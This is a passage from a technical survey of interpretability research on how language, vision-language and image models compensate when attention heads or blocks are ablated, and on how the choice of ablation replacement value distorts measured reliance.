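where Δlogit is the change in the right word's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it removes all of that, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for three fifths of the loss. If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3, which means that later components also got worse. The measure is a net figure, so damage to some later components can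 hide repair by others.

The definition covers recovery from damage inside the network. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) study a separate problem, recovery from a misspelt or incomplete prompt.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first described this behaviour, in a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The paper traced how the model does the task. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads pass this information to the last position, where it steers the three name-copying heads, or "name movers", away from "John" and towards "Mary". Two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the name they attend to.

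When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, several other heads started to copy "Mary" to the output, although they normally do little of this. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

Gong and colleagues later measured how much the backups matter. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the interaction is positive.

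Because a rise in direct effect doesn't prove that the backups kept the answer in place, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57 ± 0.09. Without the backups' response, the total loss was therefore about 0.85, three times the loss from the simple ablation. The backups' direct effects had risen by 1.11, about twice the further drop of 0.57. Other components probably cancel part of that rise, or compensate when the backups can't.

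The response was also gradual, with the backups contributing more for each additional name mover that Gong and colleagues removed. This is relevant to whether backups switch on or were active all along.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a much larger model and on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts asking for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output at the last position with its output on another prompt. Because the result varied with the choice of that other prompt, they repeated each ablation with 15 replacements.

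For each ablation, they compared the direct effects of all later layers on the model's top word before and after. The sum of the changes is the compensatory effect:

CE = Σ [DE(after) − DE(before)], summed over all later layers

In two examples, ablating an attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

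Across all prompts, the relation between the lost direct effect and the compensation was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This percentage measures how regular the response was. The share of the loss restored is given by the slope of the relation, which was below 1 for every layer after the 13th. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

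When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top word and lowered it less after the ablation, so this isn't a good example of backup heads either. Attention played a larger part when the ablated layer was earlier. The comparison doesn't work for the earliest layers, because they have almost no direct effect and matter through the later layers that use their output.

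Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that tolerate the damage.

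### How the output recovers

Backup heads depend on the content of the last position. Each head computes a query from the residual stream there, and the query determines which earlier positions the head attends to. The name movers write "Mary" into the stream, which changes the queries of later heads. Without the name movers, the later heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. Ahmad and colleagues found evidence for this in the model's weights. Across ten later heads, the strength of a head's response had a correlation of 0.82 with how well its query weights matched what two of the name movers write. The key and value weights showed no such relation.

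Reduced erasure can offset part of an ablation without any component adding new evidence for the answer. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary" and a later MLP subtracts 0.6 in response, for a net contribution of 0.4. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.4, although the head's direct effect was 1.0. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons do most of this erasing, and that these neurons differ between prompts.

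The third mechanism is the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

For example, the logit might be 15 and the ablated head's direct effect on it 0.5. If the factor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP has compensated for the ablation.

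Normalisation hides much less of the loss when researchers measure the difference between two logits. The same formula applies to this difference. If the right word leads by 3 and the head affects only that word, the first term shrinks to +0.06 and the difference falls by 0.45.

Rushing and Nanda tested how normalisation contributes to self-repair in Pythia-160M, a small language model. For one head in the last layer, they looked at the 2% of words where it had the largest direct effect. Ablating the head shrank the normalisation factor in 91% of these cases when they replaced its output with one from another text, in 99% when they used an average, and in all of them when they used zero. Replacing another last-layer head's output with zero sometimes raised the logit of the right word, even though the head had supported that word. In this model, only the normalisation comes after the last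 layer's heads, so it must have caused the rise. They estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of self-repair overall.

### Partial and noisy repair

The tasks with names and facts are narrow, so Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair on ordinary text. They ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B separately on a million tokens of the model's training data and repeated the experiment with models from other families. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete.

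Self-repair also varies widely between individual words, which the averages don't show. When the same head was ablated, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, which improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the loss when it was ablated. Rushing and Nanda reject simple rules such as "all late heads recover by 70%" and doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

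Repair varies too much between prompts to correct for with a fixed factor. If later components always restored 70% of a loss, dividing the measured loss by 0.3 would recover the original contribution. When they don't, the same division greatly overestimates the contribution for some prompts and underestimates it for others.

### Counterweights that were active all along

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that self-repair has a single explanation after all. On their account, later components counteract the earlier component's signal in every run, rather than starting to compensate only after an ablation. The ablation reduces this opposition in proportion to how much of the signal it removes.

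An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They returned to the one or two neurons in each model that carry about half of the effect on a true-or-false verdict, which they call the core. Each statement had a partner with the opposite verdict that differed in a single attribute. If *a* is a core neuron's activation on the statement, *a*′ its activation on the partner and *m* their midpoint, they set the neuron to

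a(λ) = m + (λ/2) × (a − a′)

At a dose of λ = 1, the neuron has its normal activation. At 0, it has the same activation for both statements, and at −1, it has the activation it would normally have for the other statement.

At each dose, they measured the contribution E of a later unit, such as a neuron or part of an attention head. E is how much the right verdict's lead shrinks when the unit takes its value from the partner statement under the corresponding intervention. A positive E means that the unit supports the verdict. For most units, the results lay close to a straight line:

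E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, because it contributes less when the core's signal is stronger. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. The fitted lines for two neurons in Mistral-7B show two forms a counterweight can take.

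| Dose of the core's signal | Neuron 8773 in layer 31 (own −0.393, γ −0.398) | Neuron 4907 in layer 24 (own 0.095, γ −0.093) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.791 | 0.002 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.393 | 0.095 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 0.005 | 0.188 |

The first neuron pushes against the right verdict in the intact model, and removing the core's signal halves this effect. The second contributes almost nothing in the intact model because, according to the fitted line, its own support for the verdict and its response to the core's signal cancel out. It starts to support the verdict once the signal is removed, so a researcher who compared only the intact and ablated runs would call it a dormant backup.

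Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in four models from different developers, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because they selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The same pattern appeared in versions of the models without instruction training.

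They also tested the heads of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, using two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach, seven responded linearly. All seven were counterweights, and five were documented backups. The strongest counterweight was a negative name mover, whose γ of −0.886 was seven times the next largest. Two other backups didn't measurably respond, which fits the earlier finding that some documented backups matter about as much with the name movers as without them.

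The last of the ten heads, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It gets much of the core's signal through the first negative name mover, and when Ahmad and colleagues included that head in the core, the curve became nearly straight.

### What the counterweight account changes

On this account, the opposing components have an effect in every run, so self-repair doesn't require a network to detect damage or to keep spare components for ablations that never happen in normal use. It is still unclear why training produces these opposing components, though Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers limit the loss from confident mistakes.

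The account also explains some of the noise. Any fixed replacement for the core's activation corresponds to a dose, but the researcher usually doesn't know which dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with the midpoint, 3, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −3, a much stronger intervention than inserting the partner's activation, which gives −1. An activation from a random statement may give a dose near 1, which changes almost nothing, or near −1, which reverses the signal. The measured compensation will therefore vary with the dose, even if γ stays the same.

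Ablation still understates what the ablated component supplies. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small causes a loss of only 0.28, whether the backups switch on or are merely counteracted less. If, as in the counterweight account, a later unit already cancels part of a component's signal in the intact model, this small loss is a fair measure of the component's net effect on the output but a poor measure of how much evidence it carries. Researchers tracing image information usually want to know the latter. Experiments on vision-language models are needed to determine whether their components compensate in the same way.

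The evidence does not establish a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the increases they checked, but their intervention swaps a signal rather than deleting it, so it does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They accept that normalisation matters when researchers delete a component. They also don't rule out backups that the core does not affect in the intact model and that switch on only after an ablation.

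The straight line is also an approximation. Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range, but a slightly curved line predicted them better. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the formula no longer holds. In GPT-2 small, which heads pass the test depends partly on including the intact run. When Ahmad and colleagues left it out, two of the later heads failed, and a head that the intervention cannot reach passed.

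Both tasks also have only two competing answers, which the models give at a single position. A question about a photograph can have many possible answers. With more than two answers, the same ablation is a different dose for each later unit, and no single λ describes it.

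## Compensation among attention heads and blocks in models that see

In text-only models, researchers have demonstrated self-repair by ablating one component and recording larger contributions from others. Studies of models that process images have mostly reported weaker evidence: removing several components together does more damage than expected from removing them one at a time. This evidence is weaker because parallel redundancy produces the same pattern even when no component changes its contribution, and a coarse metric can produce it even without redundancy.

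### Heads that answer from memory

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked two questions about each picture, one about the colour in the image ("What color is this strawberry here?") and one about the object's usual colour, which the model has to answer from memory ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). For each model, they kept only the pictures on which it answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 pictures.

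To find the heads that most affect which of the two answers the model gives, they swapped each attention head's output at the last position between the two runs and measured how much the logit difference between "red" and "blue" changed. They then set the outputs of the most influential heads to zero, first one at a time and then all together. The table shows the share of answers that switched to the other colour.

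| Model | Heads in the group | Memory question, leading head alone | Memory question, whole group | Image question, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 41.1% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 9.4% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 26.2% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 58.7% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 18.1% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that switched under group ablation did not switch when any one head was ablated alone. In PaliGemma 3B that share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single-head tests therefore miss much more in some models than in others.

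Lietzow and colleagues describe the missed answers as "fully compensated", but these counts could arise without compensation. If each head adds a little to the lead of "red" over "blue", ablating one leaves the top answer unchanged and ablating all of them can reverse it, even though the heads neither overlap nor respond to each other. The measured effects are compatible with this, since single ablations lowered the right answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 even when the effect was spread over many heads. Comparing the group's effect on the lead with the sum of the single effects would show whether the heads overlap. Showing self-repair would also require measuring how the other heads' contributions changed.

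These heads also favor remembered knowledge over the image. The model can answer "red" about a blue strawberry, but removing these heads usually changes the answer to "blue". Any redundancy among them is therefore in how the model uses remembered knowledge. The small changes on the image question don't show that the visual route has spare heads, because these heads were selected for their response to the wording of the question.

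### Heads that carry the image

Lietzow and colleagues also repeated the selection of heads, this time keeping the question fixed and alternating the picture between the normal and the wrong colour, which should favour heads that carry the colour itself. Ablating this second group switched 40.6% of the answers to the image question in Qwen-VL 3B, 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT, 17.4% in PaliGemma 3B, 9.0% in Qwen-VL 7B and 1.8% in PaliGemma 10B. They conclude that answers based on the image are more robust than answers based on memory.

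The reason for that robustness is uncertain. Other heads may hold the same colour information, or many heads just below the selection threshold may each contribute a little. In the two PaliGemma models, the ablation switched more answers on the memory question (35.7% and 25.7%) than on the image question, so the selection didn't isolate visual heads there. The test counts only switches to the remembered colour, so an answer that changed from "blue" to "green" would not count.

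Kim and colleagues provide better evidence of redundancy in the visual route. They replaced a head's keys and values for the visual tokens with averages, which ablates only what that head takes from the image. In 80% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference between the intact and ablated runs. They then ablated many subsets of heads and fitted a linear model to estimate each head's contribution to the answer's logit.

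Next, they tested the heads with the largest estimated contributions in two ways. With the logit scaled to 1 for the intact model and 0 when no head receives image information, let F be the value when only the chosen heads receive it, and C the value when every head except those does. If contributions simply add,

F + C = 1

so a group that reaches 0.8 alone should leave 0.2 when it is removed. Kim and colleagues found that bringing C below 0.2 took considerably more heads than bringing F above 0.8, and the gap grew with model size. For the smaller group, F + C is therefore greater than 1. The excess over 1 is the interaction between the chosen heads and the rest, so this interaction is positive.

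This test uses a continuous measure rather than a count of changed answers, so the top answer's lead absorbing small losses can't explain the result. But the final normalisation can hide part of a loss in a single logit. Kim and colleagues interpret the result as redundancy and mention self-repair as a possible reason single ablations have little effect, but they didn't measure whether the remaining heads contributed more after the ablation. The linear model also explained at least 77% of the variance on average in each of the ten models they tested, so much of the variation between subsets of heads is additive.

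Ablating progressively more heads could help show where spare capacity runs out. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by how much attention they pay to visual tokens and suppressed the top 5, 10, 20 and 50. Their PaliGemma-3B is an older 18-layer model, different from the PaliGemma 3B in the colour experiments. They used another vision-language model, Gemma-3-12b-it, to judge whether the captions and answers were accurate.

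| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

They describe the 50-head results only in words, reporting that captions became worse and relied heavily on generic language patterns. Ablating the first ten heads lowered caption performance by 5 percentage points, and ablating the next ten lowered it by another 12. Redundancy would produce this acceleration, but so would an ordering in which the later heads happen to matter more. Their samples had only 100 to 200 images, so these two drops may be due to chance, and the main results include no control with randomly chosen heads.

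The ranking also doesn't reliably identify the heads that carry evidence, because Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its contribution to the answer. The score on questions may have stayed the same because Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed heads the answers didn't need. They also mapped attention after suppressing ten heads and found it spread over the image instead of concentrating on the main subject. If backup heads had taken over, attention would more likely have stayed on the subject.

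### Comparison heads before and after training

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied attention heads involved in comparing two images. The models had to match a point marked in the first image to one of four labelled candidates in the second. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B through which tokens of the second image attend to corresponding regions of the first.

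In the original Qwen model, spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image, without changing the total, lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 44.0% when the two images showed the same scene. Guessing would give 25%. Other components therefore couldn't make up for most of the loss. When the model had to find the same part on a different object of the same kind, accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, from 46.6%.

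Zhang's attention measurements suggest that the second result reflects low use of the heads rather than compensation. For pictures of the same scene, the heads' attention from the right candidate to the marked point was 5.1 percentage points higher than from the wrong ones. For different objects, the difference was only 1.1 points, so the heads were hardly distinguishing the candidates and disturbing them removed little.

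Zhang then trained the models on the harder task in several ways, always freezing the original weights and adding small trainable updates. Arm A updated only the query and key projections of the comparison heads, which determine where those heads attend. Arm D updated the attention projections in every layer. To test how much of each improvement depended on the comparison heads, Zhang put their trained attention patterns into the original model (a transplant) and put their original patterns back into the trained model (a reset). The table shows results from one training run per arm, as shares of the accuracy gained in training.

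| Model and arm | Accuracy gained | Transplant recovers | Reset for second-image tokens removes | Reset at all positions removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, A | 28.9 points | 39% | 42% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, D | 34.8 points | 35% | 16% | 20% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, A | 22.7 points | 31% | 5% | 37% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, D | 37.0 points | 28% | 3% | 8% |

The transplant involved only attention from tokens of the second image, so it should be compared with the first reset. If the heads' attention and the other trained changes contributed separately, the two percentages would be about equal, as they are for arm A in Qwen. In arm D, the transplant recovers more of the gain than the reset removes, by 18 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in InternVL, which is the pattern of an OR gate.

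Zhang writes that other routes "compensate when the heads are reset". The arm D results are evidence that other routes exist, but not that their contribution changes when the heads are reset. Training altered every layer, so these routes may have already been improving the answers in parallel before the reset. The transplanted effect also came mainly from changed inputs to the comparison heads. When applied to the trained model's inputs, the heads' original query and key weights reproduced 83% of the effect in Qwen and 86% in InternVL. These inputs may well have helped other heads too.

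Arm A in InternVL shows how an incomplete reset can resemble compensation. Training had targeted only the comparison heads, but resetting attention from the second image removed just 5% of the gain. Resetting those heads at every position removed 37%. The rest persisted because some other heads share the updated keys, and it disappeared when Zhang reset these heads too. The first reset left much of the trained change in place, so its small effect can be explained without independent backup.

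### Size-matched nulls in an image classifier

Group ablations can also compound even without shared evidence, because a large disturbance may do disproportionately more damage than a small one. Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for this in a family of image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence while updating an internal state. It outputs a category rather than text, so the experiments test visual processing without a language model.

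Replacing a block's output *x* with its average *m* adds a disturbance Δ = *m* − *x* to the residual stream. For each ablation, Kousar and Zia also ran a size-matched null, which adds the same numbers in a shuffled order across the vector's dimensions. The null has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The difference between the two measures how much the block's content matters:

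content effect = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation

In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points on 50,000 images. Its null ablations lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so the block's apparent importance mostly reflects how fragile the network is at that position. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 95% interval from −0.049 to 0.024. The method does detect content in DeiT-Small, a classifier built only from attention layers, where one real ablation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points more than its null.

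The results for groups were different. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the single effects. To compare this with a fair null, Kousar and Zia had to preserve the way disturbances from different blocks add up. For two disturbances *u* and *v*,

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2 u·v

Shuffling the two blocks' disturbances differently tends to destroy the last term, but shuffling them the same way preserves it. With one shuffle per stage of the network, the group null caused a 7.8-point drop, 2.5 times the sum of its single effects. Across the three model sizes and both block types, real group ablations caused drops 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their single effects, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for these aligned nulls.

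Pairs of blocks gave much weaker evidence. Of 66 pairs in MambaVision-T, nine caused significantly more damage when ablated together than separately, and all nine combined blocks of the same type. For the four strongest pairs, aligned nulls reproduced most of the extra damage, and only one pair clearly exceeded its null. Testing pairs without nulls would have overestimated how much the blocks share.

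Kousar and Zia call the group result content-specific compensation. The result is good evidence that blocks of the same type jointly carry something that single ablations miss. However, they didn't record whether the remaining blocks changed their contributions, and blocks that had always held overlapping information would give the same result.

### The missing test for backup visual heads

None of these five studies tests directly for dormant backups among the visual heads of a vision-language model. With the photographs of the dog and the cat on the bed, such a test would measure every other head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the heads that normally bring "dog" to the last position. A head that contributes almost nothing before the ablation but clearly favours "dog" afterwards would be a candidate. Repeating the ablation with that head held at its output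 from the intact run, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, would then show whether its response had protected the answer. Salazar and colleagues showed that text tokens can supply the answer when the direct route is blocked, but they didn't trace this to individual heads.

Until someone runs this test, there is no basis for using the 70% recovery found in some language models to correct the result of a visual ablation. Removing a group of visual heads can also do severe damage, as it did with the comparison heads, so one can't assume other heads will always take over.

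Ablating visual heads can have little effect on a model that relies strongly on the image, even if we can't explain why. Lietzow and colleagues' recoloured pictures show this clearly, because a model can't know from memory that a particular strawberry is blue. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating the heads selected for carrying colour switched only 9% of the answers from the picture's colour to the remembered one. The intact model's answers almost necessarily depended on the image, so using that 9% to measure its reliance would greatly understate it.

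## How the replacement value can hide or exaggerate reliance

Every ablation replaces what it removes, and the measured effect depends partly on the replacement. Neo and colleagues replaced an object's visual tokens with an average visual token, Yang and colleagues used a padding vector, and Lietzow and colleagues set the outputs of attention heads to zero. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information the model was using, such as which animal is on the bed. Spoofing adds misleading information, so the model treats the photograph as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

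A measure of reliance should include only the damage from deleting the evidence. It overestimates reliance when the replacement value also misleads the model (spoofing), and underestimates it when the replacement leaves part of the evidence in place.

### What each replacement removes and leaves

| Replacement for the dog's tokens | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Everything, including what all visual tokens share | A vector unlike any visual token |
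| Average visual token | What distinguishes this photograph | What the averaged photographs have in common |
| Noise with matched mean and variance | What distinguishes this photograph | The average, plus random features |
| Noise added to the original | Part of the evidence | The rest of it, plus random features |
| Real visual token drawn at random | The local content | The content of some other patch |
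| Tokens from another photograph | What distinguishes this photograph | Evidence for whatever the other one shows |

In LLaVA 1.5's language model, a token set to zero before the first layer doesn't stay empty, because it gives the same attention score to itself and every earlier position. It therefore picks up an even mixture of their contents, including those of any intact visual tokens before it.

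Replacing a token with its dataset average can hide reliance because the average keeps evidence that is common in the dataset. Suppose one feature of a token is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. If 80% of the averaged photographs show a dog and the rest show a cat, the average is 0.6. It holds no information about the photograph being tested, but it still favours "dog". If that photograph shows a dog, the ablation removes only 0.4 of the feature's value. On the dose axis from the work on self-repair, this is a dose of 0.6 rather than 0.

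Replacing the image tokens with tokens from another photograph can exaggerate reliance. In the two-photograph example, swapping the dog for the cat moved the logit difference from 5 to −5. If the difference would be 0 for a model with no information about the animal, half of that change comes from new evidence for "cat".

Adding noise to the original value often removes too little information. Li and Janson asked GPT-2 XL for facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the words that name the subject lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing those words with a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%, so the noise had apparently left some usable information. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) reports another problem with noise in BLIP, an early vision-language model. Patching revealed no meaningful attention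 layers when noise was the corruption, but it did when the corrupted image differed from the original in one meaningful respect.

Whether a replacement reveals reliance also depends on whether the task needs the information it removes. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) tested LLaVA 1.5 on listing the objects in a photograph and on giving the coordinates of a box around one of them. Shuffling all the visual tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for naming objects from 58.1% to 62.4%, but lowered its score for boxes from 35.3% to 1.9%. Shuffling keeps the content of the tokens but destroys their arrangement, so the naming test alone would not have revealed the damage.

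### Zeroed registers in DINOv2 and DINOv3

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured how much zeroing can exaggerate reliance. They used small versions of two image encoders, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, both trained with four registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. They replaced the registers after every layer and tested the encoder's output on several tasks, including image classification and segmentation, which assigns a category to each patch. The last two columns show the average cosine similarity between the final patch vectors after replacement and those of the intact encoder.

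| Registers replaced with | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 | Patch similarity, DINOv2 | Patch similarity, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 47.6 | 0.605 | 0.584 |
| Average registers | 67.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 | 0.955 | 0.998 |
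| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 0.952 | 0.998 |

Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points, while the other three replacements changed every score by less than 1 point. The larger encoders showed the same pattern. Replacing a token with its average can still reveal that a model depends on the token's content. When Parodi and colleagues did this to the class token, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories.

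The researchers used the patch similarities to check that the harmless replacements had changed something inside the encoder. In DINOv2, a similarity of about 0.95 means that the patch vectors turned by roughly 17 degrees, yet segmentation didn't suffer. In DINOv3 they turned by less than 4 degrees, so it is unsurprising that segmentation stayed the same. Zeroing the registers also changed attention more than replacing them with the average did. In DINOv3's last layer, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.177 for zeroing and 0.001 for the average.

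Parodi and colleagues conclude that these encoders need plausible registers but not registers with the right content for the image. This holds for the tasks they tested, and there are two possible explanations. The encoder may not use the image-specific content, or it may use it but be able to get the same content from the patch tokens and the class token when the registers are wrong. The second explanation is another example of the OR gate, and it is plausible here because simple classifiers could predict the image's category from individual registers. Shuffling the registers after damaging some of the patch tokens would help to distinguish the two explanations.

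The same ambiguity applies to vision-language models. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced LLaVA 1.5's high-norm visual tokens with an average, and the model's score for naming objects rose from 58.1% to 59.5%. The tokens are therefore not indispensable for that task, but they could still duplicate information in other tokens.

### Four replacements in Qwen2.5-VL

The experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, who bypassed visual computation in selected layers, include a direct comparison of replacement values in a vision-language model. Their standard replacement for the output of a module *m*, such as the key projection, in layer *l* is

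μ(*l*, *m*) = (1/N) Σ ā(*n*, *l*, *m*), summed over N examples *n*

where ā is the module's average output over all visual tokens in example *n*. Each example therefore counts equally, however many visual tokens it has.

With this replacement, their sweeps through the layers had shown that the middle ones were the most sensitive. Replacing the outputs for text tokens did broad damage, so the early and late layers tolerate the replacement only for visual tokens.

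They then repeated the sweep from the input side on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing the outputs in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on. They compared the average with zeros, noise and a randomly drawn real activation. The average preserved accuracy most consistently in the early layers. Zeros and noise caused larger losses from the start, especially on ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions. The random activation did about as well as the average in some layers, but its results were less stable. A researcher who used only zeros would therefore have concluded that the early layers matter more than they appear to with an average.

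Each sweep used only 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences between the curves mean little. The comparison also covers only the processing of visual tokens. The evidence in the tokens still passes through in the residual stream, so overwriting the tokens themselves could give a different ranking.

The exact average seems to matter little. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated it using different numbers of examples, from 1 to 500, and found much the same pattern across the layers.

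### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least damage. Let M(x) be the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) its output when the ablated activation has the value a, and L a measure of how far the two outputs differ. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin E[L(M(x, a), M(x))], minimised over a

where E is the average over inputs. They start from the ordinary average and improve it by gradient descent.

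No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than the constant a*. A randomly chosen replacement does the average damage of the constants it might take, and none of those does less than a*. All these replacements delete the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what a* does to spoofing.

By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage in ordinary ablations. Attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small were ablated one at a time on the task with Mary and John. For the median component, replacing its activation with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using an activation from a random prompt, and 33% as much as using its average activation.

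Applying the method to the dog's visual tokens and the ring around them would mean training a vector for each of the 33 positions. The best value at one position depends on the values at the others, so the vectors have to be trained together, and a different group of tokens needs a new set. The damage should then be measured on photographs not used in training.

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't correct for redundancy, so if another token also holds "dog", the measured damage is still zero. The questions used to train the replacement vectors also need a balance of "yes" and "no" answers. Neo and colleagues' yes/no test included only photographs for which the right answer was "yes", so vectors trained on it could simply encode "the object is there". The measured damage would then be close to zero even if the model relied entirely on the replaced tokens.

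*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned replacement for all of LLaVA 1.5's visual features. Its method compares the model's word probabilities with and without the image and penalises words that the image doesn't support. On a test of 96 questions, the method scored 3.55 with zeros, 3.48 with the learned replacement, 3.22 with shuffled tokens and 3.15 with noise. These scores measure how well each contrast reduces hallucination, not how accurately each replacement measures reliance on the image. Using zeros might even improve the score by exaggerating the contrast.

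### Larger groups and less natural inputs

Redundancy is a reason to replace many tokens at once, but this makes the input less natural. In the toy model with 12 sufficient tokens, a researcher had to ablate about 544 of the 576 tokens at random to have an even chance of breaking the answer. If each were replaced with an average, the language model would receive 32 real tokens and 544 identical vectors. If it failed, the cause could be the missing dog or the unnatural input. If each replacement moves its token by a distance *d*, replacing *n* tokens moves the input by √*n* × *d*, which is about 23 times as far for 544 tokens as for one.

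Parts that are each natural can form an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle of radius *r*. Taking the horizontal coordinate from one natural point and the vertical coordinate from another can produce a point √2 × *r* from the centre, well outside the circle. Similarly, real tokens from several photographs can form a scene that no photograph would show.

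Large disturbances also complicate the test for shared evidence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their counterfactual values, and the interaction between each head and the rest of the network grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. So an interaction can be large partly because the intervention was large. Size-matched nulls control for this.

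Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced tokens in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with the average over ImageNet photographs. Their results suggest how much general damage to expect from this kind of replacement.

| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Naming objects | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
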